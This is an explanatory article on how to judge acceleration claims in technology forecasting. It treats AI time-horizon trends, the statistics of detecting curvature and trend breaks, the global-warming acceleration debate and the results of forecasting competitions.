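# The track record of acceleration claims in forecasting technology progress

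## What is an acceleration claim, and what must it beat?

Technology forecasting estimates how fast machines, materials and techniques will improve. Most forecasts start from past measurements, such as the price of solar panels, the number of transistors on a chip or, more recently, the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish. The simplest forecast assumes that progress will continue at its present rate. Other forecasters think the rate itself is rising and build that into their numbers. The two kinds of forecast can be hard to tell apart for a year or so, but after five years they may differ a thousandfold, so it matters which has the better record. Comparing their records requires care with terms, because people use "acceleration" for several different claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

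### Level, rate and scale

The level of a technology is the value of some measure of it on a given date, such as the price of a watt of solar capacity. The rate of progress is the change in that level per unit of time (the first derivative). Acceleration is a rise in that rate (a positive second derivative).

Whether a technology is accelerating depends on the scale. Suppose a quantity Y grows exponentially, so that Y = Y₀e^(kt), where Y₀ is the starting level, t is time and k is a positive constant. Its second derivative, k²Y, is positive, so every growing exponential accelerates in raw units. Its logarithm, ln Y = ln Y₀ + kt, is a straight line with slope k and a second derivative of zero. Equal steps on a logarithmic scale are equal multiples, so steady doubling looks like steady progress. Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, used such a scale in 1965 to plot the number of components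 on a chip. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains that the straight line in that plot means a constant growth rate. In raw numbers, however, each doubling added more components than all the earlier doublings combined.

A quantity can accelerate in raw units while decelerating on a logarithmic scale. If Y = t², the yearly gains keep growing, but the logarithm, 2 ln t, rises more and more slowly. The second derivative of ln Y is Y″/Y − (Y′/Y)², so growth accelerates on a logarithmic scale only if Y″/Y exceeds (Y′/Y)². A quicker test is the doubling time, which stays constant under exponential growth and shrinks under acceleration on a logarithmic scale.

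A logarithmic scale does not suit every series. *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023) gives the example of Amazon's cloud business, whose quarterly revenue grew faster than linearly but more slowly than exponentially. Taking logarithms of such a series often leads to explosive forecasts. A sensible default is the scale on which the older trend was straight, and from here on "acceleration" refers to that scale unless another is specified. For transistor counts and most technology prices, that scale is logarithmic. (Prices fall, so acceleration means a steeper fall.) The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research institute Epoch AI estimates for each AI model from its results on many benchmarks. For the ECI, the scale is the index itself, whose units are partly a matter of convention.

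### The rival forecasts

An acceleration claim is a forecast, or a premise of one, that the rate of progress has risen or will go on rising. The main alternative it must beat is a steady trend, which extends the present rate unchanged. Progress can depart from a steady trend in several ways, upwards or downwards. In the formulas below, Y₀ is the starting level, t is the time since the start, and the other letters are positive constants.

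| Forecast | Formula | Acceleration on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Y = Y₀ | None |
| Linear | Y = Y₀ + bt | Negative |
| Exponential | ln Y = ln Y₀ + kt | None |
| Damped trend | ln Y = ln Y₀ + k(φ + φ² + … + φ^t), with φ below 1 | Negative |
| Trend break | ln Y = ln Y₀ + kt, plus g(t − τ) after date τ | Only at the break |
| Quadratic | ln Y = ln Y₀ + kt + ct² | Positive and constant |
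| Double exponential | ln Y = a + b·e^(ct) | Positive and rising |
| Hyperbolic | Y = C/(T − t)^p | Positive, without limit as t nears T |
| S-curve (logistic) | Y = L/(1 + e^(−r(t − h))) | Negative |

The damped trend comes from Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, who wanted a method that could run automatically on thousands of series. It multiplies the trend by a number, φ, at each step into the future. The forecast is no change when φ = 0 and a steady trend when φ = 1. Between these values, the forecast levels off. With φ = 0.9, for example, total future growth approaches nine steps' worth of the present trend. Above 1 the forecast accelerates, which Gardner and McKenzie thought "probably a dangerous option" for an automatic system.

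S-curves have a longer history in the field. The two most common are the logistic and the closely related Gompertz curve, according to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation. In raw units, a logistic curve accelerates until its halfway date h and then slows. On a logarithmic scale, it slows from the start, though at first by too little to notice.

The names of curves can mislead because they depend on the scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of AI ability, one of which is already in logarithms. For that measure, the "linear" curve is an exponential in the original units, and the "exponential" curve is a double exponential.

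Double exponential and hyperbolic curves are both superexponential, which means they outgrow any fixed exponential, but only the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that the difference depends on how strongly progress feeds on itself. Growth is exponential if the rate of progress is proportional to the level A, and hyperbolic if it is proportional to A raised to any power above 1. A rate proportional to A·log(A) falls between these and gives a double exponential, which has doubling times that shrink towards zero but stays finite at every date.

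### Three claims under one name

Someone who says that AI progress is accelerating may mean only that the rate has risen and will now hold. This is a trend break. For example, Epoch AI reports that since September 2024 the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A forecaster who extends the 14-point line is assuming a steady trend, with no further acceleration.

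A much bigger claim is that the rate will keep rising. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gave this possibility 45% weight in its original forecasting model. Its reasons are largely conceptual. If an AI outdid people at tasks of every length, there would be no upper limit on the length of task it could handle, and a measure of task length can only reach infinity by a finite date if it grows superexponentially. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in late 2025, the group concedes that the recent speed-up in the data is not strong evidence of continuing acceleration. That seems right, because one rise in the rate does not establish that another will follow.

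Other forecasters expect the rate to fall. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to data on AI task length and found that its inflection point, where growth in the plotted quantity stops speeding up and begins to slow, had already passed. Such a forecast also rests on a second derivative, in this case a negative one, even though it can look cautious. It has to beat the steady trend just as an acceleration claim does, and the same scarcity of data makes that difficult.

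A single jump in the data can be used to support any of these claims. Anthropic's Mythos model performed above trend on agentic coding, where a model works through many steps on its own. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists four possible explanations. The result might be a fluke. Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute, which brings future gains forward and cannot be repeated at the same pace. Models might be acquiring general skills that will make progress superexponential. Or AI might be speeding up AI research itself. A fluke would be no reason to change a forecast, and the compute explanation implies that the rate of progress will fall back.

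### A worked example

A forecast that assumes acceleration soon diverges from one that assumes a constant growth rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that the time horizon doubled about every 7 months for most of METR's record, and that the doubling time had possibly fallen to nearer 4 months by December 2025.

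If a time horizon starts at 1 hour and doubles every 7 months, it reaches 16 hours after 28 months, or four doublings. If it doubles every 4 months, it reaches 128 hours in the same time, after seven doublings. If instead the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the first four take 7, 6.3, 5.7 and 5.1 months, so the horizon reaches 16 hours after about 24 months. The infinite series of doublings takes 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months in total. This is the hyperbolic formula from the table, with T = 70 and p about 6.6. For comparison, the last row below damps the 7-month trend with φ = 0.9 for every 7 months.

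| Forecast | 14 months | 28 months | 56 months | 70 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-month doubling time | 4 hours | 16 hours | 256 hours | 1,024 hours |
| 4-month doubling time | 11 hours | 128 hours | 16,384 hours | about 185,000 hours |
| Each doubling 10% quicker | 4.3 hours | 29 hours | about 40,000 hours | infinite |
| Damped 7-month trend | 3.3 hours | 8.5 hours | 35 hours | 58 hours |

The curve with shrinking doubling times, which ends in infinity, stays below the 4-month trend for about 52 months. If the result at month 28 were 128 hours, the 7-month trend would have been far too low, but so would that curve, which predicts only 29 hours. A claim that the rate will keep rising therefore has to beat a steady trend at the newest rate as well as one at the old rate.

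The date of infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%, so it would still be month 70 if the time horizon today were one second. The AI Futures Project responds that a forecaster who assumes a much lower starting level should also assume a longer first doubling time. That is a fair defence of the curve, but the forecast still depends mostly on the 10%, and the group itself describes the choice of curve and parameters as highly uncertain.

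Shrinking doubling times need not lead to infinity in a finite time. If they ran 7 months, then a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on, the trend would reach 16 hours in under 15 months, far sooner than in any row of the table except the 4-month trend's. But the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no upper limit, so infinitely many doublings would never fit into a finite time. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Those who use hyperbolic curves expect them to describe some stretch of growth well and to fail before they reach infinity.

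### How to score a forecast

One way to test a forecasting method is to hindcast, which means fitting the method to data up to a past date and scoring it on what came after. Fitting the earlier data closely does not by itself improve the score, because only the later data count. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, hindcast cost records for 53 technologies. For each past year, they estimated the rate of cost change from the five most recent yearly changes up to that point and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts to check.

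Still, the person running a hindcast already knows the outcome, and that knowledge can influence the test. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the full record. This made sense because they were interested in improving technologies, but nobody partway through those records could have known which 13 to leave out. Hindsight can also influence which curves are chosen for testing. Forecasts published in advance avoid this problem, but there are few of them and each takes years to check. They may also overlap, since ten forecasts of the same AI measure for the same year are not ten independent tests.

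For quantities that grow or shrink by multiples, the usual measure of error is the logarithm of the outcome minus the logarithm of the forecast. If the forecast was 16 hours and the outcome was 128, the error is ln 8, or about 2.1, which is three doublings. A forecast of 1 hour and an outcome of 8 give the same error. In hours, the errors would be 112 and 7, and the latest, largest values would outweigh the others.

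Lead time, or how far ahead a forecast looks, also has to match before two forecasts are comparable. Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by an average step μ plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated variance of the yearly shocks, is

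(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast date, and the τ²/m term comes from misestimating the average step. With m = 5, the result is 2.4 for one year ahead and 60 for ten years ahead, so the typical error (the square root) is five times as large at ten years. It is therefore very little evidence of acceleration if a one-year acceleration forecast beats a ten-year steady-trend forecast. Epoch AI avoids this mismatch by scoring every curve on the same unseen data, at the next data point and at up to 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead. It chose in advance to use the 6-month limit as its main measure.

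### Why a good fit proves little

Picking the curve that fits the whole record most closely is simple but unreliable, because very different curves can fit about equally well. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) fitted an exponential, a two-piece exponential, a double exponential and a hyperbolic curve to six long records of computer storage, bandwidth and calculating speed. The curves nearly coincided over the years with data but diverged widely when extended a few decades. They called goodness of fit alone "a dangerous criterion" for choosing between the curves.

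The worked example has the same problem on a small scale. After 13 months, the curve with shrinking doubling times has reached about 3.9 hours and the steady 7-month trend about 3.6. Ordinary measurement noise could easily hide that gap, yet by month 70 the steady trend forecasts 1,024 hours and the curve with shrinking doubling times is infinite.

Flexible curves also have a built-in advantage in fit. A two-piece exponential contains the plain exponential as a special case, so it can never fit worse, even if the true trend is a plain exponential. Nagy and colleagues tried to correct for this with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises each extra parameter. Their exponential had four parameters, the double exponential and the hyperbolic curve five, and the two-piece exponential six. Even with this correction, the differences among the three curves that allow acceleration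 were too small to rank them. The two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbolic curve on five of the six records, but the researchers still expected it to predict poorly, because a model that allows one change of trend in the past cannot rule out another in the future.

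## How much data does it take to tell acceleration from noise?

A forecaster who allows for acceleration has to estimate one more number than one who extends a straight line. In the quadratic curve ln Y = ln Y₀ + kt + ct², that number is the curvature, c, and the growth rate rises by 2c per unit of time. Short records contain very little information about c. The amount depends on the noise, the number of measurements and, most of all, the length of the period they cover.

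### The precision of an estimated curvature

A record contains n measurements at equal intervals, each with an independent random error of standard deviation s. If u is time counted in intervals from the middle of the record, it runs from −(n − 1)/2 to (n − 1)/2, and the curve is a + bu + cu².

Part of the u² term is redundant. Its average over the record is (n² − 1)/12, and a forecaster could get the same effect by raising the level a. Only the remainder carries information about curvature:

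q(u) = u² − (n² − 1)/12.

This shape is high at both ends and low in the middle, and no straight line can imitate any of it. Least squares, the standard method of fitting, therefore estimates c from how strongly the measurements y follow that shape:

estimated c = Σ q(u)·y / Σ q(u)².

The errors in the measurements are independent, so their variances add, and the variance of the estimate is s² / Σ q(u)². The sum of the squares comes to n(n² − 1)(n² − 4)/180, which gives

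variance of estimated c = 180 s² / [n(n² − 1)(n² − 4)].

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the mistake in c. For large n the denominator is close to n⁵, so the standard error shrinks roughly as 1/n^2.5. Van Onselen (2000), in *The influence of data quality on the detectability of sea-level height variations*, found the same dependence on n for yearly sea levels at tide gauges. The standard error of a straight line's slope shrinks more slowly, roughly as 1/n^1.5. Its formula is s√(12/(n³ − n)), which Deeg (2015) derived for the timing of eclipses in *Period, epoch and prediction errors of ephemeris from continuous sets*.

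The 2.5 figure holds only if extra points make the record longer. Extra points within the same period help far less, because they average out noise but don't give the curve more time to bend.

### A large acceleration in a short record

Suppose someone measures an AI time horizon every 2 months, with an error of 0.5 doublings (a factor of about 1.4 either way). The true doubling time falls smoothly from 7 months to 4 over 12 measurements. The growth rate rises from 2/7 to 2/4 of a doubling per step, an increase of 0.214 over 11 steps. The curvature, c, is half the increase per step, or 0.0097. The formula gives a standard error of 0.0137, so the curvature is only about 0.7 standard errors.

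The growth rate rises by 75% in less than two years, which is a large acceleration in practical terms, but a straight line can also fit most of that growth. The true curve is 0.18 doublings above the best-fitting line at the two ends and 0.11 below it in the middle, and a typical measurement error is several times larger than these gaps.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 24% of such records would give a negative estimate of c, and a forecaster would conclude that progress was slowing. If the true trend were steady, about 24% of records would still show an acceleration at least as large as the real one in this example.

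### When a quadratic term improves the forecast

A real acceleration can be worth ignoring, for a reason that takes only a few lines of algebra. Let u* be the date of the forecast. A straight line fitted to curved data will miss by c·q(u*) on average. The quadratic avoids that miss, but any mistake in its estimate of c gets multiplied by the same q(u*). Both forecasts also suffer from errors in the level and the slope and from noise in the future measurement, and these are identical for the two because q has nothing in common with a straight line. The expected squared error of the line minus that of the quadratic is therefore

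q(u*)² × (c² − SE²),

where SE is the standard error of c. The quadratic wins only if the true curvature is larger than its standard error. Lead time has dropped out of the comparison. Looking further ahead makes the choice between the curves more important, but it does not change which one is better.

Twelve months after the last of the 12 points, q(u*) is about 120. The straight line misses by about 1.2 doublings because it ignores the curvature, while the quadratic adds about 1.65 doublings of noise. With the errors common to both included, the typical total error is about 1.4 doublings for the line and 1.8 for the quadratic. So the line forecasts better here, even though it wrongly assumes steady growth.

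In the next table, the record gets longer while the acceleration continues at the same pace. The last two columns are for a forecast 12 months past the final data point.

| Points | Months covered | Doubling time at the end | Curvature in standard errors | Miss by the straight line | Noise added by the quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 4.7 months | 0.25 | 0.8 doublings | 3.3 doublings |
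| 12 | 22 | 4.0 months | 0.7 | 1.2 doublings | 1.65 doublings |
| 16 | 30 | 3.5 months | 1.5 | 1.6 doublings | 1.1 doublings |
| 20 | 38 | 3.0 months | 2.6 | 2.0 doublings | 0.8 doublings |
| 24 | 46 | 2.7 months | 4.1 | 2.5 doublings | 0.6 doublings |

The quadratic becomes the better forecast at 14 points. The curvature does not reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, until 19 points, or three years of data. With 24 points spread over nearly four years, the curvature is about four standard errors, and ignoring it would be a serious mistake. If the forecaster had taken 24 measurements during the original 22 months, the curvature would have been only 0.9 standard errors.

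A forecaster might include curvature only once it is statistically significant. This is a sensible safeguard, but it means the first significant report of an acceleration is likely to exaggerate it. With the 12 points in the example, the estimate would be significant about 11% of the time. Any significant positive estimate would be at least 2.75 times too large, because a smaller one could not have passed the threshold.

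A forecaster can also compromise by using only part of the estimated curvature. If the true curvature is R standard errors, the best fraction to use is R²/(1 + R²). In the example, this is about a third, and using it would cut the relevant error from 1.2 doublings to just under 1. But the best fraction depends on the true curvature, which the forecaster is trying to find out.

### One new result can move the whole curve

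The extra noise in a quadratic forecast comes largely from the ends of the record. Any least-squares forecast is a weighted sum of past measurements, and *Simplified Forecasting by Polynomial Regression With Equally Spaced Values* (Laderman and Laderman, 1982) contains tables of the weights. For a forecast one step past 12 points, the newest measurement has a weight of 0.33 in a straight-line forecast and 0.75 in a quadratic one.

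The gap widens with lead time. At six steps, or 12 months in the example, the weights are 0.53 for the straight line and 2.18 for the quadratic. If the newest AI model's measured time horizon were twice its true value, the straight-line forecast for a year later would be too high by a factor of 1.4, and the quadratic forecast by a factor of 4.5. A single unusually high or low measurement at the end of the record can therefore create or remove a forecast of dramatic acceleration.

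A quadratic can also mislead when there is no noise, because it describes the curvature of the entire record with one number. RealClimate's *Don't estimate acceleration by fitting a quadratic* (2012) gives a constructed example in which the rate of sea-level rise has increased over the record, yet the least-squares quadratic has negative curvature. More data of the same kind would not fix this. The formula for the standard error measures how precisely a forecaster can estimate c if the true curve is quadratic, but it doesn't test whether a quadratic is the right curve.

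### Shocks that accumulate

So far, each error has affected only one measurement. That assumption is reasonable for measurement errors, but progress itself also has lucky and unlucky periods whose effects last, as in Farmer and Lafond's random walk with drift.

To look for acceleration in a random walk, a forecaster has to work with the changes from one measurement to the next. These changes fluctuate around an average that stays constant under a steady trend and rises under acceleration, so the acceleration is the slope of a straight line fitted through them. With n measurements there are m = n − 1 changes. If each has a shock of standard deviation σ, Deeg's formula gives the slope's standard error as σ√(12/(m³ − m)), which shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1.5).

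If the same example has shocks of 0.5 doublings per step instead of measurement errors, the rate rises by 0.0195 doublings per step at each step. With 12 points, the standard error of this acceleration is 0.048, so the acceleration is about 0.4 standard errors. With 24 points, it is only 1.2 standard errors, compared with 4.1 when the errors were independent.

Including an estimated acceleration still improves a forecast only if the true acceleration is larger than the standard error of the estimate. Twelve months past the 12th point, a forecast with constant drift misses by 1.0 doubling because it ignores the acceleration, while estimating the acceleration adds 2.4 doublings of noise. The two errors are equal at 21 points. For the acceleration to reach two standard errors would take 33 points, or more than five years of data.

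Most technology series probably contain both independent errors and shocks that persist. A short record does little to separate the two, yet the length of record needed ranges from about three years to more than five depending on the kind of noise. Anyone who claims significance by assuming independent errors should at least check how much of the result holds if some of the shocks persist.

### Looking for a trend break

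A trend break is simpler than continuous acceleration and often easier to detect. Suppose the doubling time drops abruptly from 7 months to 4 halfway through the same 12 points, with the original independent errors. If the forecaster knows the date of the break, the change in slope is about 1.3 standard errors, which is large enough to improve a forecast but well short of statistical significance. With 24 points, 12 on each side, it would be 3.6 standard errors. With the original 12 points, if only the last two come after the break, the change is 0.7 standard errors, and the forecaster would do better to ignore the break even though it is real.

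When the date of a possible acceleration is known, the standard method is the Chow test. It fits one line to the whole record and separate lines to the periods before and after the date, then checks whether the separate lines reduce the squared errors by more than noise would explain. The date has to come from outside the data, so the analyst can't choose it by looking at the graph.

Usually nobody knows the date of a break in advance. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews addressed this case by computing the test statistic for every candidate date and taking the largest. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks in 1998. The largest of many statistics will be high even if nothing has changed, so it needs a stricter threshold. For a shift in a single average, with candidate dates from the middle 70% of the record, the 5% threshold rises from 3.84 for a known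 date to nearly 9. Analysts can also find the threshold by simulation. They generate thousands of artificial series with no break, compute the largest statistic for each, and see how high it tends to be.

The Dutch tide gauges show what happens without this correction. Heinen and Hoogkamer had divided six sea-level records at 1976 and found no significant increase in trend at any of them. Van Onselen then tried every division year from 1868 to 1994 for the gauge at Den Helder and found a significant increase only for 1969, 1970 and 1971. An analyst who reported only 1970 would seem to have discovered an acceleration, but testing 127 years at a 5% threshold would produce about six significant results on average by chance alone. Another weakness was a large jump between the two fitted lines, because a test that allows both a jump in level and a rise in the rate makes it easy to confuse the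 two. When van Onselen required the lines to meet, none of the six gauges had a significant late increase.

The same concern applies to the long computing records of Nagy and colleagues. They fitted a two-piece exponential, used an algorithm to choose the date of the break, and then rejected a single exponential on all six records with a test for two extra parameters. Choosing the date automatically removes the bias of human judgement, but trying every date still makes a break fit better by chance. If the test treated the date as an ordinary parameter, it overstated the evidence for a break. These records are long, so the case for some departure from a single exponential may well survive a correction.

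Even a real break may be too small to matter for forecasting. *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) compares a forecast from the whole record with one from only the data after the break. Using the whole record biases the forecast, while using the shorter record makes it noisier. If the date of the break is known, the two forecasts are equally accurate when the break is one standard error in size, the same rule as for curvature. Showing with 95% confidence that a break exceeds this size requires an estimated change of about 2.6 standard errors (a test statistic of 7.00), compared with about 2.0 (a test statistic of 3.84) to show that there was any break. If the forecaster also has to estimate the date, the break must be larger still before modelling it improves the forecast.

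Boot and Pick then applied their test to a large collection of macroeconomic and financial series. The test, which counts only breaks that matter for forecasting, found a third to half as many as Andrews's test. Forecasts that allowed only for these breaks had substantially lower average squared errors than forecasts that allowed for every break Andrews's test found. Technology series may break more sharply than economic ones, but this is direct evidence that a forecaster can respond to too many real changes in trend.

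### Penalties for extra parameters

Information criteria, such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) that Nagy and colleagues used, are a common shortcut for choosing between curves. Each criterion gives every curve a score, and the lowest score is best. The score is −2 times the logarithm of the likelihood, which is higher when the curve fits worse, plus a penalty for each parameter. The penalty is 2 in the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and ln n in BIC, where n is the number of data points. For BIC, that is about 2.5 with 12 points and 3.2 with 24.

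Astronomers have worked out how this performs for exactly the choice between a line and a quadratic. A planet on a stable orbit passes in front of its star at regular intervals, so the times of its transits lie on a straight line when plotted against the number of orbits. If the orbit is decaying, the planet arrives earlier and earlier and the line bends. *Metrics for Optimizing Searches for Orbital Precession and Tidal Decay* (2025) gives a formula for the average advantage of the quadratic under BIC. If R is again the true curvature in standard errors, the formula reduces to

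R² + 1 − ln n.

For the time horizon example, this is −1.0 with 12 points, so BIC on average favours the straight line even though the true trend is curved. With 24 points it is +14.5, which favours the curve. Replacing ln n with AIC's penalty of 2 gives R² − 1, which is positive exactly when the curvature is larger than its standard error. So AIC agrees on average with the rule for squared forecast error, and BIC is more conservative at these sample sizes.

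Neither criterion is reliable for any single short record. If the true trend were perfectly steady, AIC would still choose the quadratic about 16% of the time and BIC, with 12 points, about 12% of the time. These figures assume that the forecaster knows the size of the noise. Underestimating the noise can make a steady trend look like an accelerating one. If the forecaster assumes errors half their true size, the quadratic's average advantage under BIC, for 12 points on a steady trend, becomes +1.5.

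*Doomed Worlds I* (2024) examined the transit times of 43 ultra-hot Jupiters, giant planets very close to their stars, and then widened the error bars until they matched the actual scatter around a straight line. The evidence for a quadratic curve almost always weakened, and for some planets the straight line became the preferred model. For WASP-12 b, whose orbit is decaying, the quadratic's advantage fell from 936 to 331 but remained overwhelming. Evidence for accelerating progress should also hold up when the error bars are widened this way.

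### Series made only of records

Many technology series include only the frontier, the best result up to each date. Nagy and colleagues built their computing series this way because the historical data had many gaps, and the best machine of each period is easier to track than all of them. For many purposes, the frontier is also what people care about. But a record-setting result is more likely than others to have benefited from a favourable error.

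This bias grows with the number of competing models, so it can change the measured rate of progress. A constant bias would only raise the level of the series. Suppose that several equally capable models come out in each period and that measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The best measured result will then be above the truth by an average of 0.42 doublings with three models and 0.77 with ten. If the field grows from three models to ten, the best measured result therefore rises by about a third of a doubling, even with no progress. In the 12-point example, the entire gap between the bend at the ends and the bend in the middle was 0.29 doublings. If the extra models arrive near the end of the record, they can create the appearance of an acceleration of that size.

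Records can also hide an acceleration. A very lucky result remains the record until the underlying technology overtakes it, so the series looks flat while the technology is improving. This means the errors in a record series are not independent, so the formulas above will overstate its precision. Nagy and colleagues allowed for correlation between errors close together in time, but their model still treated each record as a trend plus symmetric noise. One check is to fit the same curves to all the results, or to a typical result for each period, and see whether the acceleration is still there.

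### The dispute over global warming

Climate scientists have debated the same statistical problem with much longer records. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, searched four temperature series for trend breaks and found none after the 1970s. In one series, the largest change was a 53% rise in the warming rate after 2012, but only a rise of more than 100% would have been significant, given the correlated noise and the search for a date. When they treated the errors as independent, they found several spurious breaks. A rise that began in 2010 would have to be at least 84% to be detectable with data to 2024, or 39% with data to 2040. Skeptical Science's *The great acceleration debate* objected that scientists expected a much smaller rise than the test could detect, which is a good reason not to read the result as evidence of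 steady warming. Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, reduced the noise by subtracting the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and solar variation. They then found acceleration with more than 98% confidence in all five of their datasets, although the unadjusted data fell short of 95%. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, accepted that the methods were generally sound but pointed out that the tests left out the uncertainty in the subtraction. The tests also did not establish which curve was right. For NASA's data, the quadratic gave a current warming rate of 0.27°C per decade and the trend break gave 0.36°C. Beaulieu welcomed Foster and Rahmstorf's study but warned that the acceleration "may prove temporary", as Tandon (2026) reported in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015*.

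## How do forecasts with a changing trend do in forecasting competitions?

In a forecasting competition, the organisers collect hundreds or thousands of real time series, hide the last few values of each and score every method's forecasts of the hidden values. The best-known are the M-competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. The 1982 competition is especially useful here because it tested one exponential smoothing method that carried acceleration forward, along with closely related methods from the same family that did not.

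### Smoothing a level, a trend and a changing trend

Exponential smoothing revises a running estimate whenever a new value arrives. The simplest version estimates only the level, S:

Sₜ = αXₜ + (1 − α)Sₜ₋₁.

Xₜ is the newest value, and α, between 0 and 1, sets its weight. The forecast for every future date is Sₜ, so the forecast has no trend.

Charles Holt's version adds an estimate of the trend, T, with its own smoothing constant, β:

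Sₜ = αXₜ + (1 − α)(Sₜ₋₁ + Tₜ₋₁)

Tₜ = β(Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)Tₜ₋₁.

The forecast k steps ahead is Sₜ + kTₜ, a straight line whose slope is the latest estimate, Tₜ. Each forecast therefore has a steady trend, although the slope changes between forecasts as new data come in.

Robert Brown's quadratic smoothing also estimates how fast the slope is changing. It smooths the data, smooths the result, and then smooths that result again:

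S′ₜ = αXₜ + (1 − α)S′ₜ₋₁

S″ₜ = αS′ₜ + (1 − α)S″ₜ₋₁

S‴ₜ = αS″ₜ + (1 − α)S‴ₜ₋₁.

Each round lags further behind the data. If the data lie on a straight line, every round adds the same lag, and S′ − 2S″ + S‴ comes to zero. If the data bend, it does not, and the method uses the remainder to estimate the acceleration, c:

a = 3S′ − 3S″ + S‴

b = α[(6 − 5α)S′ − (10 − 8α)S″ + (4 − 3α)S‴] / [2(1 − α)²]

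c = α²(S′ − 2S″ + S‴) / (1 − α)².

The forecast k steps ahead is a + bk + ½ck². Brown also had a linear method, which smooths the data only twice and forecasts a straight line.

An unexpected value changes the forecast by very different amounts under these formulas. If α is 0.3, raising the newest value by 10 units raises the forecast for 18 steps ahead by 3 units with no trend, by 21 with Brown's linear method and by 92 with the quadratic method. A forecaster would normally choose a smaller α for the quadratic method, but even at 0.1 its forecast rises by about 9.5 units.

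### The 1982 competition

Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982), in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, compared 24 forecasting methods, 21 of them on all 1,001 series. The 181 yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly series covered company and industry sales, national economies and populations. The organisers withheld the last 6 values of each yearly series, the last 8 of each quarterly series and the last 18 of each monthly series.

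The table gives the average absolute error as a percentage of the outcome, for the versions of each method that first removed seasonal patterns.

| Method | 8 steps ahead | 12 steps | 15 steps | 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trend | 17.9% | 16.9% | 21.1% | 26.1% |
| Linear trend (Brown) | 24.5% | 23.1% | 30.8% | 43.7% |
| Linear trend (Holt) | 24.8% | 23.9% | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Changing trend (Brown's quadratic) | 45.1% | 40.7% | 64.4% | 108.3% |

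Errors dip at 12 steps because only the monthly series run that far. Over the first four steps, the quadratic method was only slightly worse than Holt's method, with an average error of 14.0% against 12.1%. At 18 steps, its error was 60 percentage points higher. Brown's two methods differ only in the third round of smoothing, so comparing them best isolates its effect. Adding that round multiplied the error by 1.8 at 8 steps and by 2.5 at 18.

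The sizes of these errors are uncertain. Every smoothing method got its starting values by running backwards through the data, and Gardner and McKenzie later found that this often produced negative starting forecasts, which distorted the fit. When they started Holt's method from a simple regression line instead, its average error 18 steps ahead fell from 48.3% to 24.8%. The median error fell only from 13.6% to 13.0%, so most of the improvement must have come from a minority of series. They did not rerun the quadratic method, which has one more starting value that could be wrong, and its 108.3% error may be inflated in the same way. However, the organisers left out a few series on which a method's error exceeded 1,000%, which lowered the averages.

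The quadratic also did badly on measures that extreme errors affect less. Armstrong and Lusk (1983), in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, collected reviews from outside experts. Everette Gardner, relying mainly on median and squared errors, put quadratic smoothing among the worst methods overall and thought a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast would usually beat it. For the 68 monthly series in a smaller sample, Robert McLaughlin found that the quadratic's average error up to 12 months ahead was 20.4%, compared with 20.0% for repeating the last value.

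Adding a linear trend did not always improve forecasts either. Makridakis and colleagues ranked the methods on each series and averaged the ranks. Holt's method, which includes a linear trend, ranked 1.04 places better than forecasting with no trend on yearly data and 0.27 places better on quarterly data, but 0.15 places worse on monthly data. All three differences were statistically significant. Yearly series tend to have stronger trends, while an apparent trend in monthly series is more often noise.

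### Damping the trend

Gardner had a practical reason to worry about trends that overshoot. As Gardner later recalled, forecasts of demand for repair and maintenance parts that were too high usually led to excess stocks. Gardner and McKenzie's damped trend keeps Holt's two estimates but multiplies the trend by φ at every step:

Sₜ = αXₜ + (1 − α)(Sₜ₋₁ + φTₜ₋₁)

Tₜ = β(Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)φTₜ₋₁.

The forecast k steps ahead is Sₜ + (φ + φ² + … + φᵏ)Tₜ.

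A damped forecast can make sense even if the trend stops suddenly instead of fading smoothly. Gardner and McKenzie, in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, interpret φ as a measure of a linear trend's persistence. Suppose a trend continues at full strength until it stops, with probability φ of lasting through each step. Its chance of lasting i steps is φⁱ, so the expected growth over k steps equals the sum in the forecast. With φ = 0.9, the trend has a slightly better than even chance of lasting six steps.

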